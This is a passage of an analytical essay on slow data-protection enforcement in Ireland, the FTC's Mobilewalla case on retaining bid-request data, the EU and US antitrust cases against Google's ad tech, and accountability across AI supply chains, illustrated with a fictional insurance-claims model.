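The case still took eight years. After a news report that Google stored some users' locations even when they had paused Location History, the DPC sent Google questions on 15 August 2018 and said that it "required an urgent response". The DPC opened a formal inquiry 538 days later and took another 2,421 days to reach a decision, according to *Ireland's DPC fines Google 2,951 days after demanding an urgent answer* (Rijo, 2026). It gave no reason for the delay when it announced the fine.

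Other Irish cases took about as long, including two with no foreign regulator and no technology giant.

| Case | Started | Stage reached | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, ad auction | Inquiry, May 2019 | Preliminary conclusions, expected early 2026 | At least 6 years 7 months |
| Google, location data | Inquiry, February 2020 | Final decision, September 2026 | 6 years 7 months |
| Meta, one person's request for his data | Complaint, 2018 | Preliminary draft, October 2025 | About 7 years |
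| Irish health service, ransomware at a hospital laboratory | Inquiry, October 2019 | Draft decision, December 2025 | 6 years 2 months |
| City of Dublin Education and Training Board, data breach | Breach reported, November 2018 | Final decision, June 2025 | 6 years 7 months |

The times are only roughly comparable because the starting points and stages differ, but they still make it hard to blame most of the delay on the number of companies. The auction inquiry covered only one company's conduct, because the DPC had left the others out. Complexity may have added some time. After as long as the DPC took to fine Google over location data, the auction inquiry had still not produced preliminary conclusions. Complexity might therefore explain a year or two of the difference between the cases, but not the six and a half years common to both.

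The hospital case is the most informative because it concerned one public body, involved no cross-border procedure, and had a fairly narrow subject. The DPC completed its inquiry reports in March 2021 but did not issue a draft decision until December 2025. A gap of almost five years after the investigation had finished suggests that the DPC had too few people to prepare decisions or kept giving other cases priority.

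### Resources, priorities and lawsuits

The DPC had a budget of €29.12 million in 2025 and 295 staff at the end of the year. Its fine against Google over location data was almost 14 times that budget. It received 16,160 new cases that year, 45 percent more than the year before, while its funding rose by only about €1 million. It concluded 11,734 cases, many of them requests for advice, which take far less work than an inquiry into Google but which the DPC still has to deal with. It attributes some of the increase in cases to people using AI to write complaints, which it says makes the documents longer and more complicated.

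That surge came too late to explain why the auction inquiry made so little visible progress between 2019 and 2024. The DPC's structure may be part of the reason. It had only one commissioner in the GDPR's early years and did not reach three until October 2025. Newer cases may be moving faster. Permanent TSB, an Irish bank, reported data breaches in May 2022 and received a draft decision in August 2025, a little over three years later. One case is not much evidence, but it fits the idea that a backlog from the GDPR's first years delayed the older inquiries.

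Some critics suspect that Ireland does not want to be faster. *Nur 400 Millionen Strafe für Googles jahrelangen Rechtsbruch* (Rudl, 2026) describes Ireland as a bottleneck and links this to its dependence on tax revenue from foreign companies. The long delays in cases about a hospital and a local education board count against this explanation, because Ireland had no such reason to protect either of them. The DPC had also imposed €4.04 billion in fines by the end of 2025. Still, an understaffed regulator benefits the companies it regulates, and the Irish government sets the DPC's budget.

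Litigation seems to cause more delay after a decision than before it. Meta refused to give Veale, one of the original auction complainants, certain data it held about him, and the DPC's preliminary draft on the refusal proposed a fine of between €360 million and €430 million, according to PPC Land's *Irish High Court throws out Meta's challenge to €360-430m DPC fine*. Meta sued over the draft in December 2025 and lost in May 2026, a short interruption in a case that began in 2018. Ryan's lawsuit did not stop the auction inquiry. The prospect of a lawsuit may still have slowed the DPC by encouraging it to check every step before it showed anyone a draft, though this is difficult to measure from outside.

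Companies can delay the consequences of a decision for years. The DPC cannot collect a fine until an Irish court confirms it. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) reports that the DPC had imposed about €4.5 billion in fines by September 2026 and had received barely €20 million. WhatsApp received a €225 million fine in 2021 and did not win the right to challenge it before the EU courts until February 2026, according to The Irish Times' *WhatsApp wins right to challenge €225m Irish privacy fine* (2026). LinkedIn appealed against a €310 million fine in November 2024, and more than a year later the High Court was still considering what kind of appeal the law allowed. Irish Legal News' *Court determines preliminary issues in LinkedIn appeal of 2024 DPC decision* reports that the court has since settled that question.

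Courts can suspend orders as well as fines. In 2025 the DPC ordered TikTok to stop sending European users' data to China unless it complied with the GDPR within six months. TikTok argued that compliance would cost billions of dollars and force it to relocate thousands of staff. The High Court suspended the order until the appeal, on condition that TikTok told its users more about the transfers. Google could make the same argument against an order on its auction, pointing to the income of every publisher that sells through it.

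Google has challenged the location fine in court, according to The Irish Times' *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data* (2026). The company says that the case concerns old policies and that it began changing its practices in 2019, for example by letting users delete their location data automatically. The DPC examined only the period up to 4 February 2020, so its decision does not settle whether Google's current practices are lawful. It gave Google six months to comply, but the order comes too late to help people whose locations Google recorded under any practices it has since changed.

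## What happened when regulators pursued companies that harvest auction data?

The Irish inquiry into Google concerns a company that sends bid requests. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, brought a case against Mobilewalla, a data broker that received bid requests and kept data it was never meant to keep.

### How a losing bidder keeps the data

Suppose Ana checks a weather app on her phone with location sharing on. The app sells an advertising slot through an exchange where a company called Pinebid is registered as a bidder. Pinebid receives a bid request containing the phone's coordinates, the time and the phone's mobile advertising identifier, a number the operating system assigns so that companies can recognise the phone across apps. Pinebid bids too little to win, so it pays nothing, but it saves the request.

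Pinebid saves another request the next morning when Ana checks the forecast at work, and a third when she is in a clinic's waiting room. Each request reveals little, but Pinebid can sort the requests by identifier and see where the phone has been. Its overnight location is probably Ana's home, and other brokers sell services that match identifiers to names and addresses. A company that wants the data more than the ad slot has a reason to bid low, because winning costs money.

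The exchange's terms may forbid all this, but staff at the FTC, like the ICCL, note that little or nothing technical prevents it.

### What Mobilewalla did

Mobilewalla, based in the state of Georgia, bid for advertising slots on behalf of clients and also sold data about people. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Mobilewalla, Inc*, alleges that the company kept the contents of bid requests even when it lost the auction, although the exchanges' terms prohibited this. Mobilewalla estimated that about 60 percent of its consumer data came from auctions between January 2018 and June 2020. It bought the rest from other brokers and data companies.

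Mobilewalla estimated that it collected 77 million advertising identifiers paired with locations in 2018, 273 million in 2019 and 269 million in the first half of 2020. These add up to 619 million, but the FTC announced a total of "more than 500 million", presumably because some identifiers appeared in more than one year. The total exceeded two billion when identifiers without a location were included. Mobilewalla advertised data from more than 40 countries, and one person can have several devices, so this total is not a count of Americans.

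The company sold some of the data as raw coordinates with times and identifiers. It also sold lists of people with something in common, such as pregnant women or Hispanic churchgoers. To make these lists, it drew a boundary, called a geofence, on a map and searched its records for phones that had been inside. Because it kept all its data indefinitely, it could do this for events long past. After the protests over the killing of George Floyd in 2020, it published a report on the protesters' race, which it had inferred partly from the places of worship where their phones had been.

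Some uses of the data had nothing to do with advertising. Mobilewalla drew geofences around nurses' homes and certain healthcare centres for a client that wanted to recruit the nurses from a competitor. It also tried to track union organisers and passed on people's location histories for government purposes.

Mobilewalla relied on its suppliers to obtain consent for the data it bought, much as Vectaury had done in France. Some suppliers collected data from thousands of apps, but Mobilewalla typically looked at what three to five of those apps told users, and only once. An employee wrote "This deal is dead" when a potential client asked for specific consents from Americans.

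### Why the FTC called this unfair

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, so the FTC relied on section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

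The FTC's *Mobilewalla, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2024) lists five practices that the agency considered unfair:

- selling sensitive location data
- targeting people by sensitive characteristics
- collecting data from auctions that Mobilewalla had not won
- using location data without checking for consent
- keeping location data indefinitely

The FTC's allegation against Mobilewalla about auction data was new. Khan, Bedoya and Slaughter (2024), in *Statement of Chair Lina M. Khan*, counted Mobilewalla as the agency's fifth location-data case in 28 months. The other four, against Kochava, X-Mode, InMarket and Gravy Analytics, mainly concerned selling people's locations or using them without proper consent. ICCL's *FTC acts against RTB company Mobilewalla* (2024) announced that the FTC had ordered "several" brokers to stop collecting auction data, but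 the agency made allegations about that practice only against Mobilewalla.

Two of the five commissioners disagreed about whether keeping data from a lost auction was unfair in itself. Andrew Ferguson, who became the agency's chair in January 2025, thought it was. He accepted that breaking a private contract is not enough to violate section 5, but argued that the exchanges' terms also protected people from having their data combined, linked to their identities and sold. People could not avoid that risk because they did not know Mobilewalla existed. Ferguson added that Mobilewalla would have been liable even without a contract, so an exchange could not make the practice lawful by relaxing its terms.

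Melissa Holyoak voted against the Mobilewalla case. She had supported the action against Kochava because selling someone's location can injure them directly, but she saw no facts in this complaint showing that collection alone had injured anyone. Khan and colleagues replied that a federal court in Idaho had already accepted that an invasion of privacy can be a substantial injury on its own, and noted that Mobilewalla had also sold the data it collected.

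The second reply is convincing about Mobilewalla but does not answer Holyoak's objection. If Pinebid kept Ana's requests for its own profiles and never sold them, the FTC would have to argue that storing them was itself likely to injure her. Ferguson's reasoning might not cover that case, because it relied on what Mobilewalla did with the data after collecting it. Mobilewalla settled, so no court decided the question.

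### What the order bans

The FTC announced its settlement with Mobilewalla on 3 December 2024 and had finalized it by 14 January 2025, when MLex published *US FTC finalizes settlement barring Mobilewalla from selling sensitive location data* (2025). The order lasts 20 years, with certain exceptions.

| Subject | What Mobilewalla must do |
|---|---|
| Auction data | Collect and keep it only to take part in the auctions |
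| Sensitive places | Stop using or selling data about visits to places such as clinics, churches, union offices, protests and military sites |
| Homes | Stop selling location data that could reveal where a person lives |
| Suppliers | Assess each one within 30 days of an agreement and stop using location data without consent |
| Individuals' requests | Name the companies that received a person's location data in the past year; delete the data on request |
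| Old data | Delete past location data, unless it has proof of consent or makes the data anonymous or non-sensitive, and tell customers to do the same |
| Retention | Publish a schedule for deleting data and follow it |

The order includes no fine for past conduct. Each future violation of it could cost up to $51,744, so the total could be large if every unlawfully kept record counted as a separate violation.

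The ban on keeping auction data is stricter than the retention schedule. Ferguson pointed out that Mobilewalla could set a retention period of many decades by arguing that somebody might one day buy the data. It can't make that argument for auction data, because selling data later is not part of participating in an auction. The ban covers both won and lost auctions, and the FTC's summary of the order contains no exception for people who consented. A company might still argue that it needs years of old bid requests to estimate what future ad slots are worth, and it is unclear from the summary whether that counts as participation.

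The right to ask Mobilewalla who received her data would have helped Ana more than anything Harbour News could tell her, but she would first have needed to know that Mobilewalla had her data.

### Judging one company without tracing the chain

The FTC needed to know what Mobilewalla had kept, what it had done with the data and how that could hurt people. Much of the evidence was in Mobilewalla's own emails and estimates. The FTC did not have to decide whether the app, the exchange and Mobilewalla jointly controlled the data, a question that the Belgian authority and courts spent years on in the case against IAB Europe. It also did not have to identify the other bidders or trace a particular person's data from an app to a buyer.

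European regulators can do much the same, as the CNIL did with Vectaury. That case depended on proof of consent, whereas the FTC's ban prohibits using auction data for a different purpose even with consent. Khan and colleagues described a wider move away from remedies based only on consent, partly because most people never deal with companies like Mobilewalla.

Judging one company is simpler, but it was still slow. The conduct described in the complaint began in 2018, and the order came more than two years after news outlets exposed it in 2022. The theory also depends on showing injury, which is easier with precise locations than with other data. Ana's visit to the article on depression revealed something just as private, but the complaint covers where people went in much more detail than what they read. The auction ban covers consumer information generally, but most of the order's other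 restrictions apply only to location data that is precise to within 1,850 feet (about 560 metres).

### The complaint about Google and foreign bidders

Six weeks after the FTC announced the Mobilewalla case, two campaign groups, the American Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the ICCL's Enforce unit, asked it to act against Google, which sends out auction data. Their *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, Penalties, and Other Relief* (2025) argues that Google's auctions break section 5 and the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act, a 2024 law that bars data brokers from giving sensitive data about Americans to countries such as China and Russia or to companies they control.

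EPIC's *Google and CEO Sundar Pichai Under Fire for Sending Americans’ Data* (2025) describes the complaint as the first under the new law. The article says that Google's auction system operates on 33.7 million websites and in 92 percent of Android apps, and that Google sends large amounts of sensitive data to China and other foreign adversaries.

This law also avoids the question of joint control. The FTC would have to establish who controlled a recipient, but not what the recipient did with the data. Google could therefore be liable for sending a bid request to a prohibited company, even if the company deleted it immediately. The FTC would first have to decide whether an ad exchange counts as a data broker under the law, which Google would have a strong incentive to dispute.

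By June 2025, no enforcement action had followed and the FTC had not answered requests to confirm an investigation, according to a newspaper passage reproduced in EPIC's *The New York Times* (2025). The agency may have been investigating without saying so. Meanwhile, PPC Land's *Google sued over RTB data transfers to Baidu, ByteDance and Temu* reports that a private plaintiff has sued Google over transfers to bidders linked to Chinese companies.

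### Ireland's location-data seller

*Security concern as tens of thousands of phone locations for sale*, a September 2025 report by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, showed how easily a stranger could buy this kind of data. Journalists posed as the founders of a data analytics firm and received a free sample covering 64,000 phones in Ireland over two weeks. They could follow phones from prisons, military bases and health clinics to particular homes. The seller offered a continuous feed with a delay of one to three days.

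The Data Protection Commission (DPC) moved much faster than it had with Google's auctions. Within about a week of the programme on 18 September, it had used its legal powers to obtain the dataset and identify two companies, one of them Irish, and had visited an office in Dublin (DPC, *Update from the DPC regarding RTÉ's Prime Time Investigation*, 2025). By 6 October, the Irish company had agreed to suspend for at least 28 days all services that used Irish users' locations (DPC, *Further Update from the DPC regarding RTÉ's Prime Time Investigation*, 2025).

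The suspension was voluntary and did not establish that the company had broken the law. The announcement mentions only Irish users, so it gave no assurance to people elsewhere. The Data Protection Commission (DPC) also found linked companies in other EU countries, where other regulators were responsible. The DPC was still investigating at the end of 2025, and one of its commissioners expected the case to finish by the end of 2026 (Newman, 2026, *Irish privacy watchdog seeks to finalize 'legacy' cases in 2026, commissioner says*).

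Nobody has publicly established that the data came from auctions. The sellers told RTÉ that phone owners had given permission through the terms of their apps, but did not identify the apps. An app can send locations straight to a broker through code built into it, or include them in bid requests, and a buyer could not tell which from a list of coordinates. Google's auctions are an unlikely source if, as the DPC says, they do not disclose precise locations, but the data could have come from another exchange. Mobilewalla had obtained precise locations from auctions and from other brokers.

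### One recipient among thousands

The order against Mobilewalla stopped the company from misusing bid requests, but it did not require any exchange to send fewer of them. By December 2024, the FTC had brought one case about harvesting data from auctions, while Google alone allowed 4,698 companies to receive Americans' data, by the ICCL's 2022 count. The Law Society Gazette's *Illicit personal profiles of web users sold in ad auctions* reported an earlier ICCL count of 1,218 companies receiving Google's auction data in 2020.

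This comparison exaggerates the shortfall, because most recipients may follow the rules and a single auction may reach only dozens of them. But if just 1 percent of the 4,698 companies harvested data, there would be 47 to pursue. The FTC brought about two location cases of any kind a year up to December 2024. At that rate, it would need roughly 22 years to pursue all 47, even if no new harvesters appeared.

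An agency does not have to sue every company if a few cases deter the rest. Large DSPs with reputations to protect may well have checked their retention rules after the Mobilewalla order. Deterrence is weaker for companies that do not expect to be caught. Mobilewalla advertised that it held more than five years of data, and the Irish company was selling to strangers, so outsiders could discover what data they had. A bidder that used old requests only to improve its own profiles would be much harder to find.

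Removing data before the broadcast protects people from every recipient, including those no regulator has heard of. If an exchange replaces Ana's coordinates with the name of her city, no losing bidder can use the exchange's requests to follow her from home to a clinic. The exchange would also have to make web addresses less specific to hide that she had read about depression, but advertisers would then know less about the page they were paying to appear on.

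## Did Google see more of the auction than everyone else?

Most companies in the auction could see little beyond their immediate partners, and even accountants could trace only a small part of advertisers' spending from end to end. Google was in a different position because it ran a leading exchange, two of the main tools for buying slots, and the software that many publishers used to choose advertisements. The European Commission and an American court have both found that Google illegally used this position to favour its own exchange.

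### One company at every stage

Ana's page load also needs a publisher ad server, the program a publisher uses to manage its advertising space and make the final choice of which advertisement to show. Google's ad server is DoubleClick for Publishers (DFP), which came from its purchase of DoubleClick in 2008, and its exchange is AdX. Advertisers can buy through Google Ads, Google's most popular buying tool, or through Display & Video 360 (DV360), a DSP for large advertisers.

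If Tarn Boots uses Google Ads to buy an ad on Harbour News through AdX, and Harbour News uses DFP, Google handles every step of the sale. It can record what Tarn was prepared to pay, which bids competed, what Harbour News received and what Google kept. Tarn and Harbour News each see only their own side of the transaction.

### How Google's exchange learned its rivals' best bid

Publishers tried to increase competition for their slots through header bidding, in which code near the top of a page offers the slot to several exchanges before the page contacts Google. Kirkwood's *Can the EU Still Break Up Google?* (2026) dates the technique to 2014.

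Suppose Harbour News offers Ana's slot this way, and the best bid is Midmarket's €4.20 per thousand showings. The page passes that bid to DFP, which compares it with any bid from AdX. DFP gave AdX the value of the best rival bid in advance, whereas in a sealed auction AdX would have had to bid without it. If an advertiser on AdX was willing to pay €6, AdX could win with €4.21, and Midmarket had no chance to raise its bid.

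Harbour News may have lost 79 cents per thousand showings, because AdX's advertiser might have offered €5 to be safe if AdX had been bidding blind. That is a better comparison than the €4.20 the newspaper would otherwise have sold the slot for, against which it seems to gain a cent. Midmarket's position also gets worse over time. It wins only when nobody on AdX will pay a cent more, so it tends to be left with the slots that Google's buyers valued least. Its advertisers get poorer results and have a reason to lower their bids.

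The industry called this practice Last Look. An older feature, First Look, let AdX choose slots before other exchanges could compete, according to PPC Land (2026). Harbour News might have tried to compensate by setting a higher minimum price for AdX than for Midmarket, but Google banned this in 2019 with its Unified Pricing Rules.

### How Google's buying tools steered money to that exchange

The second practice concerned where Google Ads placed advertisers' bids. Suppose Tarn Boots sets a budget in Google Ads, and Ana's slot is for sale on both AdX and Midmarket. Google's software chooses between the exchanges for Tarn. The European Commission's *Commission fines Google €2.95 billion over abusive practices in online advertising technology* (2025) describes how Google Ads avoided rival exchanges and placed its bids mainly on AdX. If it does so here, Midmarket never receives Tarn's bid and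 cannot pass it on to Harbour News, however low its fee.

Many advertisers use Google Ads, so Harbour News needs AdX to reach them. As more publishers use AdX, it becomes more attractive to other advertisers. The Commission concluded that the two practices together strengthened AdX's central role and Google's ability to charge a high fee for it. PPC Land reports that Google charged about 20 percent for more than a decade.

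Digiday's *The EC further pushes to rein-in Google's ad tech monopoly* reports that the Commission found DV360 systematically reduced its bids on rival exchanges. PPC Land describes American court filings about Project Poirot, a Google programme that began in 2017 and allegedly cut DV360's bids on competing exchanges by up to 90 percent. A 90 percent cut would reduce an advertiser's €4.20 bid on Midmarket to €0.42. Harbour News would see a low bid and might reasonably conclude that Midmarket had poor buyers.

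### The European decision

The Commission opened its case in June 2021 and decided it on 5 September 2025. It found that Google dominated the European markets for publisher ad servers and for buying tools, and had abused both positions since at least 2014. The Commission fined Google €2.95 billion and ordered it to end both practices and to remove the conflict of interest that comes from acting for buyers and sellers while running the exchange between them.

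Google called the fine "unjustified" (Tamsut, 2025, *European Commission fines Google in ad-tech antitrust case*) and has appealed. Its 17 arguments include that the Commission misjudged the markets and exceeded its powers by ordering Google to stop the conduct (MLex, 2026, *Google's appeal grounds published in fight over €3bn EU adtech antitrust fine*).

The Commission had given Google 60 days to propose a remedy and signalled that probably only a sale of part of the business would be enough. In November 2025 Google mainly offered to change its behaviour, and the Commission asked hundreds of interested parties for their views. A year after the fine, the Commission still had not decided whether to break up the business, according to Euractiv's *Un an après, l’UE bute à nouveau sur le démantèlement* (2026). EU law allows a forced sale only if no behavioural remedy would work equally well,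 or if an equally effective one would burden the company more than a sale. Google can now point to an American judge who thought behavioural remedies were enough.

### The American ruling and remedies

The US Department of Justice sued Google in January 2023, and 17 states are also plaintiffs. On 17 April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema, of a federal court in Virginia, ruled that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for publisher ad servers and ad exchanges. She also found that Google had unlawfully tied its ad server, DFP, to its exchange, AdX. Witnesses testified that publishers had to use DFP because only DFP gave them full access to Google's advertisers through AdX.

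The government failed to prove a third monopoly, in advertiser ad networks, which would have covered Google Ads. The Commission had defined the market differently, grouping ad networks with DSPs. Both authorities found that Google had too much power over publishers' ad servers, but disagreed about where else it had such power.

Brinkema rejected a break-up on 2 September 2026 and made her reasons public two weeks later. The table shows how she dealt with the main proposals.

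| Proposal | Court's decision |
|---|---|
| Sale of AdX | Rejected |
| Release of DFP's final auction logic as open-source software | Rejected, but Google must publish documentation explaining how DFP picks a winner |
| Later sale of the rest of DFP if competition did not recover | Rejected |
| Connection of AdX and DFP to Prebid | Ordered |
| Data for publishers on winning and losing bids | Ordered |
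| Ban on Google Ads favouring Google's own tools | Ordered |
| Duties on DV360 | Declined |
| Rules against retaliation by Google | Almost all declined |

Prebid is open-source software that many publishers already use for header bidding. Once Google connects AdX to it, Harbour News could collect bids from AdX and Midmarket side by side and send them to any ad server. Harbour News could then leave DFP without losing Google's advertisers. *Unsealed ruling orders Google to open AdX and DFP to Prebid* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google must make these connections "functionally equivalent" to its internal ones.

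A connection is useless if it delivers bids too late. Rajeev Goel, chief executive of PubMatic, a rival SSP, added that publishers need comparable terms, usable information and the ability to change suppliers without ending up worse off. Rijo (2026), in *PubMatic CEO says Google needs up to 15 months to open AdX*, points out that PubMatic is suing Google over the same conduct. These conditions are still sensible, and someone with access to both connections could test most of them.

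The court called a break-up "neither realistic nor needed". Its reasons included uncertainty over appeals, possible harm to small businesses, and the lack of a committed buyer for AdX. Montoya (2026) objects in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* that the judge played down evidence that Google invented new tactics whenever it dropped an old one. If that evidence is right, a list of banned practices will not be enough, and the remedy will depend heavily on whether anyone can detect new ones.

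### What the monitor can inspect

A court-appointed technical monitor will supervise Google for six years, with full access to its employees, systems and source code. Harbour News could only guess at DFP's rules from the bids that won and lost. The monitor could read the code that chooses the winner and compare it with Google's published documentation. The monitor could also check whether AdX receives rivals' prices early, time AdX's replies through Prebid, and ask engineers why they made a change. The court has also provided for a technical committee and a possible extension of the remedies, according to Journal du Net's *Procès Google adtech* (2026).

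The remedies cover only open-web advertising, such as banners on ordinary websites, and only slots sold at auction, with an exception for some direct deals. They would therefore apply to Ana's visit to Harbour News but not to the weather app on her phone. They impose no requirements on DV360, although the Commission found that Google had used it to favour AdX. The American judge considered DV360 too weakly connected to the conduct in her case.

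Six years of supervision may also be short. PPC Land reports that government lawyers asked for ten years, while Montoya reports that they asked for fifteen. The court expects Google to carry out the changes within 15 months, so if the six years start when the judgment takes effect, the finished system could be supervised for less than five years.

These terms are not final. *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on 2 October 2026 the two sides filed a 41-page draft judgment showing both versions of the disputed passages side by side. They disagreed about the deadlines, the monitor's authority and publishers' rights to data. Under Google's wording, publishers outside the United States, such as Harbour News, could wait up to 24 months. Brinkema had not signed a judgment by 6 October. The Justice Department was still considering its options in September,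 and Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal* reported that the department might challenge the refusal to break Google up.

### Opaque to everyone, or to everyone except Google?

A system may prevent everyone from finding out how it produced a result, or everyone except its main operator. Harbour News gets no answer in either case, but the remedies differ. If the operator has the answer, a court can order it to explain the result or send someone to inspect its system. If nobody has the answer, companies must first start keeping records or stop doing what they cannot trace.

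Prices and auction rules were mostly hidden from everyone except Google. DFP could send AdX the best rival bid only because Google's software had that bid and Google chose how to use it. According to PPC Land, Google also varied its fee from sale to sale starting in about 2015, taking less when a rival's offer was high and recovering the difference where it had no competition. A publisher could hardly have detected this from its own revenue.

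Google still could not see everything. Like Midmarket, it could not see what Pinebid or any other outside company did with the data in a bid request, or what a reseller like Crosslot kept from a sale that bypassed Google's products.

Perhaps no Google employee could have explained the whole system, and the engineers who worked on DV360's bids may not have known how DFP chose a winner. But Google could bring those engineers together and examine its own code and records, which Harbour News could not do. Under Thompson's test, Google has no reasonable excuse for not knowing the rules it wrote, while the newspaper has one for not knowing about a secret price advantage.

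### Does anyone become answerable for Ana's data?

These cases make Google accountable in Bovens's sense, because it must explain its conduct to authorities that can impose consequences. The Commission finished its case in just over four years, while the Irish data protection inquiry into the same exchange began two years earlier and still has no announced decision. But the cases concern how Google treated competitors and customers. National courts must accept the Commission's decision as proof that Google acted illegally, so a publisher could use it to claim lost revenue. Ana would have to show that Google harmed her by favouring AdX, and the exposure of her interest in depression is a different kind of harm.

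Some of the remedies may help Ana anyway. In the United States, Google faces limits on using data from its own services, such as YouTube, when it bids for open-web slots. This could reduce how much data about Ana is used to price an advertisement. The European Commission had found that integrating Google's products gave its buying tools "significant user data advantages". However, the American limit applies to how Google bids, so Google could comply and still collect the data.

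Other remedies could spread Ana's data further. Header bidding offers the same slot to several exchanges, and each exchange may send a bid request to its own list of DSPs. If connecting AdX to Prebid helps smaller exchanges compete, more companies may receive her data each time she opens an article. Records of losing bids could also reveal personal information. For example, they might show that a maker of antidepressants bid unusually high for one visitor at 9:14 on Tuesday. If Harbour News could match that entry to Ana's account, it would learn what the advertiser had inferred about her. Google could reduce this risk by removing visitors' ID numbers and grouping the bids, but that would make the records less useful to a publisher checking how an auction worked.

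The EU has already faced this conflict over search. Under the Digital Markets Act, a law on the largest platforms, Google must give rival search engines and AI chatbots daily records of searches with an approximate location. Rijo (2026), in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*, reports that Google tried and failed to remove most of the unique queries. Those are often the searches most likely to identify someone, because they may contain a name or a rare illness, but they are also valuable to small rivals, which see few of them. Google's privacy objections to sharing may be valid even though they also serve its commercial interests.

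Publishing the auction's rules avoids the problem, since nobody needs Ana's data to understand how DFP picks a winner. The monitor's access to source code could also help protect privacy, because Google's code determines which details go into a bid request and who receives them. But the monitor's job is to check how Google treats its rivals, and Google could pass that check while sending Ana's details to every exchange on equal terms. The Irish regulator would have to ask separately whether Google should send them at all.

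## Are AI supply chains built like ad auctions?

An AI supply chain is the group of linked companies whose models, data, tools and services together produce an AI system's output. As in an ad auction, no participant sees the whole of it. Ana could not trace her data forward to the companies that had received it, whereas someone harmed by an AI system's decision often knows which company made the decision but struggles to trace back what went into it.

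### One refused claim

Suppose a pipe joint fails in Marta's kitchen and water ruins the floor. Her home insurance covers sudden leaks but not gradual ones. Her insurer, Alder, wrongly classes the leak as gradual and refuses her €1,800 claim. Marta and the four companies in this example are fictional.

Alder is the deployer, the organisation that uses the AI system in its own work. It rents a claims tool from Claimwright, the system provider, which built the tool around a general AI model and sells it under its own name. Quillon, the model provider, trained the model, which runs in the data centres of Stackhouse, a cloud provider.

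Alder uploads Marta's form and her plumber's report. Claimwright's software adds written instructions and sends everything to the model through Stackhouse's application programming interface (API). An API lets one company's software call another's. The model returns a score from 0 to 100 for how likely it is that the leak was gradual. Alder has set the tool to refuse small claims automatically if they score 80 or above and to pass all other claims to an employee.

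The plumber wrote that the joint had failed suddenly and mentioned an old stain from an earlier repair. The model returned 83. Three weeks earlier, Quillon had replaced the model with a new version that does better on most tasks. The old version would have returned 74, and an employee would have read the report and paid the claim.

| Company | What it knew | What it controlled | What it could have recorded |
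|---|---|---|---|
| Alder (insurer) | The policy, the claim, how often it refuses such claims | The threshold of 80; whether an employee checks refusals | The documents, the score, the threshold and any human check |
| Claimwright (software company) | Its instructions to the model; its test results with the old version | The instructions; which model the tool calls; whether to retest after an update | The full request and reply; the versions of the model and of its own software |
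| Stackhouse (cloud provider) | Which customer called which model, and when | Access to the model; how long old versions stay available | The time, model version and settings of each call |
| Quillon (model provider) | How it trained and tested the model; what it changed | The model itself; when to replace it | Each version, its test results and the reasons for the update |

Quillon's update and Alder's threshold together caused the wrong refusal, and either might have been harmless without the other. Claimwright did not know that this update had raised the scores, but that is a poor excuse under Thompson's test, because it knew that updates can do so and did not retest. If Alder's refusals of leak claims jumped in the same three weeks, Alder had a warning too, although it could not have learned the cause from its figures.

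Anyone with all four sets of records could work out what happened, but Alder has a contract only with Claimwright, much as advertisers often had one only with their agency. Another drawback of keeping more records is that the plumber's report and Marta's form would sit on four companies' servers. It would work nearly as well if Claimwright kept the full text once and Stackhouse and Quillon kept only times and version numbers.

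Employers that buy hiring software are in a similar position to Alder. In *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) reviewed research and regulation on tools that combine parts from several vendors. A program that extracts details from CVs may show no bias when tested alone but contribute to discrimination once an employer combines it with a particular ranking algorithm and cut-off. Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that even if every company cooperated, no single one could see enough to audit the whole system.

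Alder and its suppliers could still test the complete tool together by running a thousand past leak claims through it before and after each update. Somebody would have to organise and pay for these tests, and repeat them often. Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that vendors and employers adjust these systems continuously, while regulations are written on the assumption that an annual audit is enough.

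### How far each company can see

*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) explains why examining one organisation at a time is not enough. Veale had also complained about Google's auctions in 2018.

They begin with interdependence. Each company does something the others need, but they do not need one another equally. Claimwright's product stops working without Quillon's model, while losing one customer would barely affect Quillon. Quillon can therefore dictate the contract, change the model or withdraw it. A large cloud company may also appear at several points in the same chain. Stackhouse could host Quillon's model, Claimwright's software and Alder's files, so a fault there could affect all three.

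According to Cobbe and colleagues, a company can usually see only one or two steps along the chain, as far as its "accountability horizon". Alder knows Claimwright and may know that the tool uses Quillon's model, but it probably does not know who supplied Quillon's training data. Quillon may not know that anyone uses its model to decide insurance claims. This makes risk assessment difficult, because an assessor needs to know both how one company built the model and how another uses it, and often nobody knows both.

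Responsibility can then fall on a company that cannot fix the problem. Cobbe and colleagues describe how providers use service contracts to keep control of their technology while disclaiming responsibility for what happens when customers use it. Under data protection law, the customer is probably the controller and the provider usually claims to be a processor, even though the provider largely determines what the product can do. Whatever duties the law gives Alder, it cannot retrain Quillon's model, though it can raise the threshold or have an employee check each refusal.

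*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why a company like Alder may not know about a risk in a product it has bought. The supplier may know of the risk but keep it confidential, the supplier may not know of it either, or the risk may arise only when several companies' components work together. A duty to disclose known risks would help only in the first case. In Marta's case, Quillon could have disclosed only that it had updated the model, because the danger came from combining the update with a threshold Quillon had never heard of. Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated user primarily responsible but also give suppliers duties according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm.

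On Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend one another's work, a review of Cobbe and colleagues' paper suggests more bleakly that it may be impossible to identify which company, or even which combination of companies, caused a given output. This seems too pessimistic for a fixed chain with good records. If Stackhouse still has the old version of the model, Claimwright can submit Marta's documents to both versions and compare the scores. The review's conclusion is more plausible where nobody kept the documents or the old version.

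### How people in the chain pass responsibility along

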